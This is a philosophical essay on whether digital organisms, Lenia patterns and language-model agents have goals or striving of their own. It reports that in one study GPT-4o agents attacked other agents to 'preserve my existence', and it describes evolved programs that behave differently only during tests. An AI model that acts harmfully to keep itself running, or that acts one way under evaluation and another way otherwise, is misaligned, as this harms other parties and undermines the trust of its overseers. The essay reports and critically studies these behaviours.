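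The first copier may have arisen by luck, which would make it poor evidence of an inner drive. Its later behavior looks more like life, since it converts the strings around it into copies of itself and competes with other copiers for space. Nobody gave it this goal, but people did choose a language, BFF, that made copying easy by including instructions for copying a byte from one place to another. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and may then jump elsewhere in the program. The shortest copier they could write in it was 60 bytes long, and none arose from random code, even in a variant that allowed a 25-byte copier.

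The idea of undesigned replicators is much older than this work. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces it to the mathematician Nils Barricelli. In his simulations, self-copying structures emerged from simple interacting elements.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) combined self-replication that nobody designed with tasks that people chose. The experiment used 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long, written in machine code for the Z80 microprocessor. Each program had to compute the value of a polynomial. If it succeeded, its chance of interacting with another program rose from 30% to as much as 100%. Success did not copy the program, however, so one that solved its task but couldn't copy itself would eventually be overwritten by copies of other programs.

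Both abilities evolved. The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later copiers needed only a few bytes, which left room for code that solved the task. These shorter copiers would probably have replaced the first ones even without the tasks, because they tolerate mutations better, but the tasks made them spread much faster.

Cicala and colleagues also penalised programs for the time they spent on a task by reducing their chance of interacting. Programs evolved to halt as soon as they had an answer. In a minority of runs, they halted early only during the test. A storage location called register D held the test input, which was usually not zero, but it always held zero when two programs interacted. Some programs checked the register and stopped early only if it was not zero, which saved time on the test without interrupting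 their copying. The researchers had set the task and the penalty, but they had not programmed in this distinction between tests and interactions. This is a very simple case of a program adjusting its behaviour to its circumstances in a way that helps it reproduce.

In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), self-copying programs had to solve tasks together to get the energy they needed to run. They evolved strategies that did not destroy their partners.

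### Patterns that hold their shape

The programs so far mostly copy themselves. Patterns in Lenia, a system that Bert Wang-Chak Chan introduced in 2019, are better known for staying intact. Lenia is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to the same local rule. Each cell holds a value between 0 and 1, and at every step the rule is:

new value = old value + Δt × G(U)

Here U is a weighted average of the values around the cell, G is a function that raises the cell's value for some averages and lowers it for others, and Δt sets the size of the step. If the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1, Lenia sets it to the nearer limit.

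Under most rules, any pattern fades away or spreads without limit. Under a few, a compact pattern keeps its shape and moves across the grid by growing new cells at the front while those at the back die. The rule doesn't specify the pattern, which exists only because the cells happen to sustain it. Many such patterns are fragile, and a collision can destroy them.

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, looked for sturdier moving patterns. Their search algorithm picked a target position on the grid, then adjusted the rule and the starting pattern until a compact pattern arrived there. It gradually moved the targets further away, and later placed them among random obstacles. Ten searches produced 1,600 combinations of rule and starting pattern. Of these, 486 produced lasting, moving patterns, and 261 of those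 survived more than 95% of the obstacle tests. A random search through 117,000 combinations, using the same amount of computation, found only 20 that did as well.

These patterns have no brain or other central controller, and they can detect an obstacle only when it disturbs their shape. The best ones change direction, recover their form and move on. They also survived most obstacle courses harder than those in the search, and they coped with moderate random noise. The researchers supplied target positions as a goal during the search, but a finished pattern has no target and simply follows the rule. The 20 patterns from the random search never had a target, so this kind of resilience can arise without a search that aims at it, although it rarely does.

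Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, tested four patterns from Chan's catalogue that nobody had designed or evolved to avoid anything. They made some regions of the grid invisible, so nearby cells had to calculate their averages from the visible cells alone. This disturbs a pattern and can kill it. They released each pattern in ten such environments, facing each of 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the invisible regions or move along their edges. The fourth usually died when it met one.

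The researchers then placed small invisible patches on different parts of each pattern to find out why. The patches that caused the sharpest turns were generally next to spots where a patch destroyed the pattern. A pattern that nearly fell apart took a long time to regain its shape, and it could change direction as it did so because the rule doesn't favour any direction. Avoidance therefore comes from the same process that maintains the pattern's shape, without any representation of danger. Cool and colleagues suggest that the pattern's goal may be to persist in a recognisable form. They also point out that it could just as well have turned towards the invisible region, so the avoidance looks more like a fortunate result of its shape than the pursuit of safety.

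Self-maintenance and reproduction can also occur together. The model in *Continuous Game of Life* (2026) produces patterns that move and copy themselves, and *Flow-Lenia* (2025) describes evolution in a version of Lenia that keeps the total amount of matter constant.

### Language-model agents that run out of energy

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of human writing. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used eight of these models to control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay put. It gains 50 from food and uses 150 to produce an offspring. Agents can also share energy, or kill others to take theirs. The instructions describe these rules but don't tell the agent to survive.

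In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two of Google's Gemini models attacked in half. Neither of Anthropic's Claude models ever attacked, and one of them shared its energy in 83% of trials. One GPT-4o agent explained its decision by writing that it had to "take immediate action to preserve my existence".

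In another test, agents had instructions to fetch treasure. All but one of the models always headed for it when the path was safe. When the path crossed a lethal poison zone, GPT-4o and three others headed for it only a third of the time, but three models still always did.

This evidence is weaker than Masumori and Ikegami suggest. They consider it the first empirical evidence of genuine survival instincts in such agents, but every percentage they report is a multiple of one sixth, so there may have been only six trials for each model in each condition. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The instructions also include the rule that agents die if their energy runs out, and each agent receives a list of its descendants and its age in "steps survived". A model trained on many stories about survival could easily recognise this setup as another such story.

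A change of wording supports this reading. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. They take the fall as a sign that the earlier attacks reflected real instinct rather than game-playing, but it could equally mean that the model does whatever suits the kind of scene it is given. They trace the behaviour to human writing and leave open whether the agents form goals or only reproduce patterns. On either reading, the apparent goal of survival came from people's writing about their own lives and from the training that taught the models to imitate it, not from a programmer's instruction or a fitness function in the simulation.

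In other simulations, the designers build in more of the pressure to survive. *OpenLife* (2026) describes six language-model agents designed around their own persistence, with an energy budget. Running out of energy counts as death. People did not direct the agents' daily behaviour, but they repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. *TerraLingua* (2026) gives its agents scarce food, limited lifespans and the ability to reproduce. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents spend energy whenever they generate text and shut down when they have none left, but the paper uses "survival" only as an analogy and does not imply that the agents are alive.

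Death is also different for these agents than for Avida organisms. An Avida organism's program is gone once a new offspring replaces it. When one of Masumori and Ikegami's agents dies, the simulation stops sending requests to a company's language model on that agent's behalf, but the model itself does not change.

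## Do these programs have goals, or do observers only describe them so?

A thing has conation only if it has its own survival, growth or reproduction as a goal. Whether any program has such a goal depends partly on what it means to have one, and philosophers and biologists have given at least four accounts of this. A bacterium has goals under all of them, but whether a digital organism does depends on the account. Some researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness so that the answer would depend less on the choice of definition.

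### Four accounts of having a goal

On the *behavioural* account, a thing has a goal if it tends to reach the same end from many starting points and to recover when disturbed. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* uses a version of this idea from an essay by Alex Flint, in which a system moves towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, despite perturbations. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) contrasts a ball, which rolls wherever someone pushes it and does not come back, with a thirsty animal, which will travel a long way to find water. The behavioural account doesn't require a mind. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) notes that cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) helped to separate goals from conscious intentions in the 1940s.

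On the *etiological* account, which Varner used to define biological interests, goals depend on history. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, illustrate it with a frog that snaps its tongue at small black spots. Frogs have this reflex because such spots were usually flies, and eating flies helped earlier frogs survive and reproduce. The reflex is therefore for catching flies, even if a particular spot is something else.

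On the *organisational* account, goals depend on what a system is doing now. The account grew out of *autopoiesis*, or self-production, an idea the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing the components it needs to continue. The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio later developed this idea into a theory of biological autonomy and function. In López-Díaz and Gershenson's summary, a part has a function if its activity helps maintain or reproduce the organisation that makes this activity possible. For example, the heart pumps the blood that keeps the whole body alive, including the heart. The system's basic goal is to keep itself going. Nobody has to assign it that goal, and even a frog that came into existence by chance would have it.

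The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways an observer can predict what a thing will do. We can use the laws of physics, or consider what its designer built it to do, or take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as an agent that uses its beliefs to get what it wants. Anything whose behaviour we can predict in the third way is an intentional system. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) quotes Dennett's reply to people who doubt that a chess computer really has beliefs and desires. Dennett wrote that the doubt is misplaced because the definition requires only that "one can explain and predict their behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires".

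### A thermostat and a bacterium

A thermostat has a goal on the behavioural account, since it brings a room back to 20°C whether someone opens a window or lights a fire. We can also take the intentional stance towards it by saying that it wants the room at 20°C and believes the room is at 18°C. We can then predict that the heating will come on, though we could predict this just as easily from knowing how thermostats work.

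On the organisational account, a thermostat has no goal of its own, because it does nothing to produce or repair itself. On the etiological account, the answer depends on whether selection must be natural or can include an engineer choosing the parts for their effects.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar passes every test. It finds the sugar from many starting points, it inherited sensors that helped its ancestors feed, and it uses the sugar to rebuild itself. We can also predict its behaviour fairly easily by supposing that it wants sugar. The bacterium and the thermostat both respond to feedback, so the behavioural account alone cannot explain why many people think that only the bacterium has goals of its own.

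### Beer's analysis of the glider

The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells turn off or stay off. A *glider* is a group of five "on" cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

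The cognitive scientist Randall Beer first analysed the glider as an autopoietic system in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). He treats each application of the rule to a cell as a process. The states of the cell and its eight neighbours determine whether that cell turns on, turns off or stays as it is, and the result helps determine what happens to the cells around it at the next step. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul map all the processes that sustain a glider across the different surroundings it can survive, and find 352 processes with 5,912 links between them. All but 32 of these processes, which involve "waste" cells left behind as the glider moves, form a closed network in which each process helps make others possible.

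The glider therefore seems to produce itself, but *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports that Beer found the same for a *block*, a square of four "on" cells that never changes. Both patterns meet Maturana and Varela's two conditions for autopoiesis, which concern the closure of the network and its boundary. A block persists much as a pebble does, so if conation is supposed to distinguish an oak from a pebble, a closed network of processes cannot be enough for it.

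Beer and colleagues also worked out when a glider survives, using a region of 78 cells that contains the glider, its immediate surroundings and the cells just beyond. There are about 144 quadrillion ways to fill this region with a glider at its centre, and the glider lasts until the next step in only about 183 trillion of them, or 0.13%. This figure makes gliders look more fragile than they usually are, because it counts every arrangement equally and most arrangements are crowded. A glider in empty space can travel forever. But gliders do nothing to avoid danger. Beer and colleagues note that the outer cells, which the glider cannot sense, affect whether it survives.

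On the behavioural account, then, the glider has at most a very weak goal, since it copes with so few disturbances. It has none on the etiological account, because it has no ancestors that selection could have acted on. The intentional stance adds nothing, since anyone who knows Conway's rule can predict exactly what a glider will do without it.

### An evolved Avida organism

Avida organisms best fit the etiological account. In the organism that Lenski and colleagues studied in detail, the instructions for the operation EQU persisted because of what they do, just as a maple's roots did. However, *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* describes selection in Avida as combining an intrinsic criterion, self-reproduction, with an extrinsic one that the researcher sets. The code for copying meets the intrinsic criterion, while the code for EQU meets the researcher's.

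The etiological account also has a strange result for the 170 self-copying programs that LaBar and colleagues found among random strings. Like a maple that formed by chance, such a program has no goals when it first runs. But after some generations of selection, a descendant with exactly the same code would have the goal of copying itself. Someone who thinks conation depends only on what a thing is like inside will find this hard to accept.

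The organisational answer depends on whether reproduction counts as well as self-maintenance. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) treats the computations by which an Avida organism gains energy as the digital analogue of metabolism. Running code gains the organism energy to run more code, which is a loop of sorts, but it does not rebuild the organism. The organism's code stays in memory until another program overwrites it. The organism does build its offspring, so if helping to reproduce an organisation is enough to give a part a function, the copying instructions have one.

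On the behavioural account, an individual program is a poor candidate for having goals. If someone disables an instruction it needs for copying, it cannot repair itself and will never reproduce. A population recovers much better, because undamaged relatives soon replace the damaged programs.

The intentional stance is also more useful for populations. "They want to reproduce faster" helps predict how a population will evolve, but is a poor guide to which instruction an individual will run next. The stance can even mislead. In Cicala and colleagues' experiment, some programs checked a register and halted early only during a test. If a researcher changed the zero in that register outside a test, they would presumably halt early there too. An observer who thought the programs knew they were being tested would not predict this.

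| | Behavioural | Etiological | Organisational | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, but the goal concerns the room | Only if a designer's choices count as selection | No, it does not maintain itself | Works, but adds little |
| Glider | Barely, as it survives few disturbances | No, it has no history of selection | Yes if a closed network is enough, but then a block passes too | Possible but pointless |
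| Evolved Avida organism | Weakly for an individual, more clearly for a population | Yes, although researchers set some of the selection | Only if reproduction counts as well as self-maintenance | More useful for populations than for individuals |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Works fairly well |

### Measuring what information does for survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a measure that would apply to any physical system, living or not. They define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for it to maintain its existence. To test whether a system has any, we compare how it runs normally with how it runs after we scramble the correlations between it and its surroundings.

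Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three examples. Swapping rocks between fields makes them no more likely to crumble within a year. Moving hurricanes to other places with warm seas and cool air barely changes how strong they are an hour later. But if we swap birds that have hidden food for the winter, they can't find the food in their new surroundings, and more of them die. Only the birds have information that matters much to their survival.

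The measure needs a number for how well a system persists, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call its *viability*, V. They usually set it equal to minus the system's *entropy*, S. Entropy measures, in bits, how widely the system's possible states are spread. If a system is equally likely to be in any of four states, its entropy is 2 bits, because 2² = 4. Living things have low entropy in this sense, since only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium. The value of the information is the difference in viability at the end of the chosen period:

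value = V(links intact) − V(links scrambled) = S(links scrambled) − S(links intact)

In an example with invented numbers, food lies to the left or right of a simple creature, under a red or blue leaf, and all four combinations are equally likely. The creature starts with the correct side and colour stored, which is 2 bits of information, and goes to the stored side. If it finds the food, it lives and is in one of four equally likely states, one for each combination it could have stored. If it doesn't, it dies and decays into one of 1,024 equally likely states, which have an entropy of 10 bits.

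1. With the links intact, the creature always finds the food. Its entropy at the end is 2 bits.
2. With the links scrambled, it goes the wrong way half the time. Its entropy is now 1 + (½ × 2) + (½ × 10) = 7 bits, where the 1 comes from the uncertainty about whether it is alive.
3. The value of the information is 7 − 2 = 5 bits.

If we scramble only the colour, the creature still always eats and its entropy is still 2 bits. Only the information about the side affects its survival, so the creature has 1 bit of semantic information, even though it started with 2 bits of information about its environment.

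Kolchinsky and Wolpert tested the measure on a slightly richer model, in which food appears in one of five places in a row and the agent starts in the middle. The agent has 2.32 bits of information about the food, which specify its location exactly. Only 1.37 of these bits are semantic, because the agent can reach food in any of the three middle places immediately and gains nothing by distinguishing between them. In another version, the agent is programmed to move away from food. Its information then has negative value, because the agent would do better without it.

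These examples concern information that a system has at the start. A bacterium collects information as it swims, and for such cases Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the continuing flow of information from the environment to the system. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), Maurizio Magarini reported that bacteria following chemical signals can survive best without having as much information as possible, and that their survival depends more closely on this flow of new information. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes a model in which researchers added noise to a forager's senses. The forager's expected lifetime fell only once the noise passed a threshold, so it could lose some information without harm.

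Entropy is a poor measure of viability for software. If deleting a program leaves its memory blank, the memory is certain to be in one particular state, so its entropy is zero and the deleted program would count as maximally viable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert recognise that low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system is still viable, or even the same system, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. As an alternative, they suggest using the probability that the system is in a state from which it can still maintain itself. This would suit programs better, but someone must decide which states qualify.

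### Other measures and criteria

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, measure how a system and its environment affect each other. Their system was ten cells that followed one simple rule, joined to an environment of 200 cells that followed another. They flipped single cells and tracked the effects. Their *coupling* score is S × (X + Y), where S is how far a change inside the system persists there, X is how much such a change affects the environment, and Y is how much a change in the environment affects the system. The score was positive for 1,625 of 2,000 pairs of rules, although none of these systems had a task to perform or anything to regulate.

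They also showed that two controllers can have the same coupling score but opposite effects. Each controller had to match a random signal despite some noise in its sensor, memory and output. One gave the response its memory indicated and succeeded 78.8% of the time, while the other gave the opposite response and succeeded 21.2% of the time. Both had a coupling of 0.758. LuValle and colleagues proved that a controller cannot beat chance at this task unless information passes through each of its stages, but the second controller's results show that this is not sufficient. If survival depended on the task, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's value of information would be positive for the first controller and negative for the second.

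A different approach measures how well a goal predicts what a system does. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss one such measure by MacDermott and colleagues. A mouse in a maze scores highly for the goal of reaching cheese if it always takes the best route, and scores zero if it moves at random. Rajcic and Søgaard object that many goals predict the same behaviour. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An Avida organism raises the same problem, because the goals of earning energy and of making copies might predict its behaviour equally well.

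They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score for it only shows how well a formal model fits a system. This conclusion is too strong if it means no description is better than another. If we replaced the cheese with other food, or fed the mouse first, some of the proposed goals would make wrong predictions. But their objection shows that watching a system in a single environment will seldom reveal its goal.

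Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look at how a system works instead of what it achieves. They distinguish three classes:

- Class I systems react to their current input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have a memory, but the rule by which they respond never changes.
- Class III systems change their own rule as a result of their activity.

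On this view, only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. An individual Avida organism would probably not qualify, because its code normally stays the same throughout its life and mutations appear in its offspring. The rules of its lineage do change over time, but through selection among individuals.

### The thermostat objection

Critics say that an account of goals that includes thermostats is too generous to tell us anything about striving. The intentional stance is especially open to this objection. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) develops a mathematical version of it and proves that every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. For example, we can say that a rock's goal is to do whatever it does, so it always achieves its goal perfectly. *A "Good Regulator Theorem"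 for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, that an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at regulating something as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. These beliefs may also be trivial, and they come from the observer's interpretation.

These proofs show that being able to describe a program as having goals is no evidence that it strives, but they don't show that all such descriptions are equally good. Dennett required the description to be useful for prediction, which excludes the rock but probably not the thermostat. He never meant his definition to pick out the systems that "really" have desires.

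Even if a thermostat has a goal, that goal concerns the temperature of a room, whereas conation is directed towards a thing's own continuation. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure reflects this difference, because feeding a thermostat false readings makes the room too hot or too cold but usually doesn't change how long the thermostat lasts.

The reply does not work for every machine. Many computers have a sensor that speeds up a fan when the processor gets hot. If a computer would burn out without this protection, scrambling the sensor's readings would make it break down sooner, so the computer has information that matters to its own survival. Few biocentrists would say that it strives. The organisational account excludes the computer because it does not produce its own parts, but it is doubtful that Avida organisms meet that condition either. The etiological account, if it counts only natural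 selection, excludes the computer and includes the Avida organism, but it also implies that the first self-copying program in a line has no goals.

Kagan and colleagues exclude ordinary thermostats because the rules these devices follow are fixed. However, a thermostat that learned a household's habits and adjusted its own rules would seem to reach Class III. The condition therefore gives a reason to deny agency to simple devices, but it doesn't identify what a bacterium has that a sophisticated thermostat lacks.

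### Where does the system end?

All these measurements require someone to decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its environment. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this makes agency relative to the observer. They start from four conditions for agency by Barandiaran and colleagues: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to its circumstances. They argue that an observer must make a further choice to judge whether a system meets each condition. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C, unless we add a principle that rules this goal out as meaningless.

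The experiments confirm that the choice of boundary matters. In one of LuValle and colleagues' pairs of rules, the environment affected a six-cell system more than the system affected it. When they widened the system to 20 cells, the system had the larger effect. They also changed which cells followed which rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of moving the boundary. Beer and colleagues derived the glider's limits from its own network of processes, but they still had to decide what counts as its end, and they counted any disruption. The limits would have been different if they had allowed a glider to fall apart and immediately re-form, so they call their result "still partially observer dependent".

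Kagan and colleagues reply that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it can no longer be an objective feature of a system. That doesn't quite follow. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we have chosen that, describing the car differently doesn't change its speed. Likewise, once we have chosen a boundary and a period, it is a matter of fact whether scrambling a system's information shortens its life. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary and period that give the highest score, so that the measure itself would determine which systems are agents. LuValle and colleagues propose checking whether a result holds across several plausible boundaries.

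Both suggestions could help show that a goal is not just a product of one way of drawing the boundary. But the choice of boundary also matters morally, because biocentrists ascribe moral considerability to individual organisms, and the highest-scoring boundary might enclose a colony, a whole population, or a program together with the computer that runs it.

### From a positive measurement to conation

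If researchers scrambled the information a digital organism receives and it then survived for less time, they would have shown that its use of information about its environment helped it survive. This would be better evidence of conation than lifelike behaviour, because it would rule out programs that merely look busy and those that persist only because nothing disturbs them.

A positive score would not show that survival was the organism's goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. They chose persistence because a system usually has to exist to achieve anything else, which is a reason to expect positive scores from systems with all sorts of goals. The self-cooling computer would also score positively. To infer conation from the measurement, we would also need to know why the organism uses information in this way, and the etiological and organisational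 accounts still differ on what would answer that. The measurement also does not detect feeling or settle moral standing. Kagan and colleagues want to describe all systems with the same informational properties in the same terms, but they add that this does not make the systems morally equal.

A low score would not rule out conation either. A seedling might grow just as well after we scrambled its information if every place we could move it to had plenty of light and water. A mutant bacterium that swims away from food has a negative score, but it might still be striving and doing it badly.

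An evolved Avida organism would probably get a low or negative score too. If researchers scrambled the link between the numbers it reads and the correct answers, it would get less energy and copy itself more slowly. But its survival depends mostly on whether new offspring, including its own, overwrite it. If it had fewer offspring, they would be less likely to overwrite it, and it might live longer. The information that may shorten its life also helps its lineage spread, so the lineage's score could be strongly positive. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, the lineage would then be an agent, and the individual program would hardly be one.

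## Does a program need a body and a metabolism before it can strive?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure applies to any physical system, whatever it is made of. Some philosophers think the material matters more, holding that a thing can strive only if it has a body that it must keep rebuilding. If they are right and programs have no such body, then no digital organism has conation, however well it uses information to persist.

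### Life as a form of organisation

In 1989 Langton described life as "a property of the organization of matter", rather than of the kind of matter involved (quoted in Rocha 2026, *The logical mechanisms of life*). On this view, carbon chemistry is only one way to produce the right organisation, and a computer might be another. Most writers, unlike Olson, use *strong artificial life* to mean the belief that software can be alive in this way.

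Langton's favourite example was Boids, a program in which simulated birds follow simple rules and form a flock. He granted that Boids are nothing like birds, since they have no physical structure. But he held that flocking Boids and flocking birds are two instances of the same phenomenon, because only the parts are artificial and the process is genuine. He was right if flocking is just a pattern in how positions change, but not if it requires bodies that move through space together, because the positions of Boids are only numbers in memory.

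The physicist Steen Rasmussen offered a more general argument, which Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, sets out:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process.
2. Life is a physical process.
3. There are criteria for telling living things from non-living ones.
4. Therefore life is possible in a computer.

Rasmussen's argument would also prove that a computer can contain a hurricane, since hurricanes are physical processes and we can tell them from calm weather. The premises support only the conclusion that a computer can simulate life, so Rasmussen needs a further reason to think that simulated life is life.

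### Storms, calculations and copies

Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life: Synthetic Versus Virtual*, recounts an argument Langton made to him in a pub in Flanders. Langton imagined a computer that started with every detail of the early Earth and simulated evolution until it produced a virtual Langton and a virtual Harnad having the same conversation in the same pub. If every property of the real biosphere had a counterpart in the virtual one, Langton asked, how could Harnad deny that the virtual life was real?

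Harnad answered that even a complete description isn't the thing it describes. A perfect simulation of the solar system would predict every planet's position, but it would contain no gravity, and nothing in it would orbit anything. Its symbols stand for planets only because somebody interprets them that way. Harnad accepts that an artificial system made of materials very different from those of known organisms could be alive if it had the right causal relations with the real world. He denies only that computation alone could be alive.

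The American theoretical biologist Howard Pattee drew a similar distinction between a *simulation*, which stands for something else, and a *realisation*, a material thing that performs the function itself. A flight simulator never leaves the ground, however accurate it is, while a crude paper plane flies. Pattee did not think this distinction ruled out living programs. Olson quotes him asking why we should restrict life to non-symbolic environments, and Rocha reports his suggestion that artificial organisms might count as realisations if they could make measurements, that is, classify the things around them. In *The Physics of Symbols*, Pattee is less favourable to abstract models of this kind, because they apply equally to living and lifeless systems.

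Calculation is the usual counterexample to Harnad, because a computer that simulates addition really adds. Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, proposes a test for which other properties a simulation really has. A property is an *organisational invariant* if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, whatever the parts are made of. Digestion fails the test, because if we gradually replaced a stomach's parts with metal ones that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food. Flying fails too, since we can park a plane without altering how its parts affect one another. Chalmers argues that most mental properties pass, including belief and learning, which depend on a state's causes and effects.

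Whether a thing strives, like whether it believes something, seems to depend on what its states cause. But conation is directed at the thing's own survival, growth or reproduction, so we have to ask whether a program's activity really affects the program or only represents an effect on something else. When a program simulates a bacterium eating sugar, nothing gets fed, and the simulated meal does not help the program last. But when an Avida organism copies itself, one stretch of memory really comes to hold the same instructions as another, whether or not anyone is there to interpret it.

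Harnad could reply that the program only copies symbols, and that people interpret this as reproduction. But a chemist could say much the same about a dividing bacterium. A digital organism that copies itself is more like a simulated calculator, which really calculates, than a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet. So a program could in principle be directed towards reproducing itself. Whether it could also be directed towards staying in existence depends on whether anything it does keeps it in existence.

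### Which thing would be striving?

To find out what keeps a digital organism in existence, we first have to know what it is. Olson considers four answers and finds problems with all of them.

Patterns of information don't change. If someone corrupts a copy of a program, that copy is damaged, but the program itself, which a company can copyright, stays the same. Living things grow and die, so an organism can't be a pattern of pure information, though many enthusiasts say it is. It is also hard to see how something that never changes could strive.

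Olson objects to the alternative view that the organism is an electrical process. If such a process can be alive in the same sense as an animal, then so can an elephant's metabolism, which is also a process and at least as complex. We would then have to count two living things where we thought there was one, the elephant and the chemical activity inside it.

Olson thinks it more defensible to say that the organism is a piece of the computer. Chemical activity unites lifeless atoms into a bacterium, and electronic activity might similarly unite some metal and silicon into a living thing. This organism would be "more vegetable than animal", because it could move only by spreading into other parts of the hardware. It would leave "a wiry corpse" when the program stopped.

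Finally, the organism might inhabit a virtual world the programmer created. Olson compares this with the idea that Tolkien created a planet full of hobbits by writing a novel. Programs generate far more detail than novels, but adding detail to a description doesn't make it more likely that anything fits it.

The hardware answer fits Avida badly. A computer may move a program's data from one memory chip to another while the program runs. If the organism were a piece of hardware, the move would seem to kill it and create a new one, although nothing in its behaviour had changed. A process could survive the move, which is a reason to say the organism is a process, even if that means accepting an extra elephant.

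### Boden's three meanings of metabolism

A running program uses electricity, and its defenders sometimes call this its metabolism. The British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden thought that they were using the word too loosely. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, distinguishes three meanings:

- **Energy dependence.** The thing needs energy in order to exist. Programs qualify, because pulling the plug destroys their whole virtual world.
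- **An energy budget.** Each individual has its own limited supply of energy, which it spends on its activities, and it dies when it can get no more. Elmer and Elsie, two robot "tortoises" that Grey Walter built around 1950, met this condition by breaking off what they were doing to recharge their batteries.
- **Bodily self-maintenance.** The thing uses matter and energy to build and repair its own body. This requires many interlocking chemical processes, some of which store energy for later.

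Boden argues that by "metabolism" biologists mean bodily self-maintenance, which rules out both programs and robot tortoises. She tests this view on *Creatures*, a computer game whose inhabitants, called norns, each hatch with a simulated brain of 1,000 neurons and a body chemistry based on 255 substances. Some players mourned norns that died. But a norn contains no actual glucose, and Boden concludes that it has only a model of a metabolism.

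Avida's energy is harder to classify than a norn's glucose. An organism with less of it executes fewer instructions, so the energy is more than a picture of food. But the organism doesn't collect or store electricity. Avida gives organisms with more energy more turns on the processor. Boden thought that allocating computer power in this way was no substitute for metabolism. Koh and Ling (2013), however, argue in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* that some computer viruses are as alive as bacteria. They draw on an earlier argument that a virus metabolises because it uses electricity and processor cycles. But this use shows only that the virus depends on energy, as a torch beam does.

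Boden defends metabolism as essential to life on the grounds that advances in biology keep confirming its importance. But biologists have studied only life on Earth, and with a single example we cannot tell which features are essential. Rennard calls this the small sample problem. *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (Chu and Ho, 2007) found no convincing example of a living system in a computer, but also no hard argument that life can't be a computational process. Boden also doesn't argue that *striving* requires metabolism, which is what matters if moral standing is based on conation.

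### The argument from need

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, did argue for it in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone lasts because its matter stays where it is. An organism lasts by replacing its matter, as it continually takes in new material and gets rid of the old. Jonas called this a "needful freedom", because the organism isn't tied to any particular matter but must always obtain more. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

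1. An organism exists only while it keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings.
2. It has to bring about this exchange through its own activity.
3. Its existence is therefore never secure, and depends on what it does.
4. It therefore has a stake in continuing to exist, and things in its surroundings can be good or bad for it.

Jonas argued against the cybernetic claim that feedback is enough for purpose. An organism has to keep functioning to exist, whereas a thermostat still exists when someone switches it off, so it makes no difference to the thermostat whether it runs.

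Varela, one of the two biologists who introduced autopoiesis, similarly denied that there can be a disembodied theory of life and said that simulations "can only be a help, not a reconstitution" (Varela 1997). Shortly before his death in 2001, he worked with the biologist and philosopher Andreas Weber to connect autopoiesis with Jonas's ideas.

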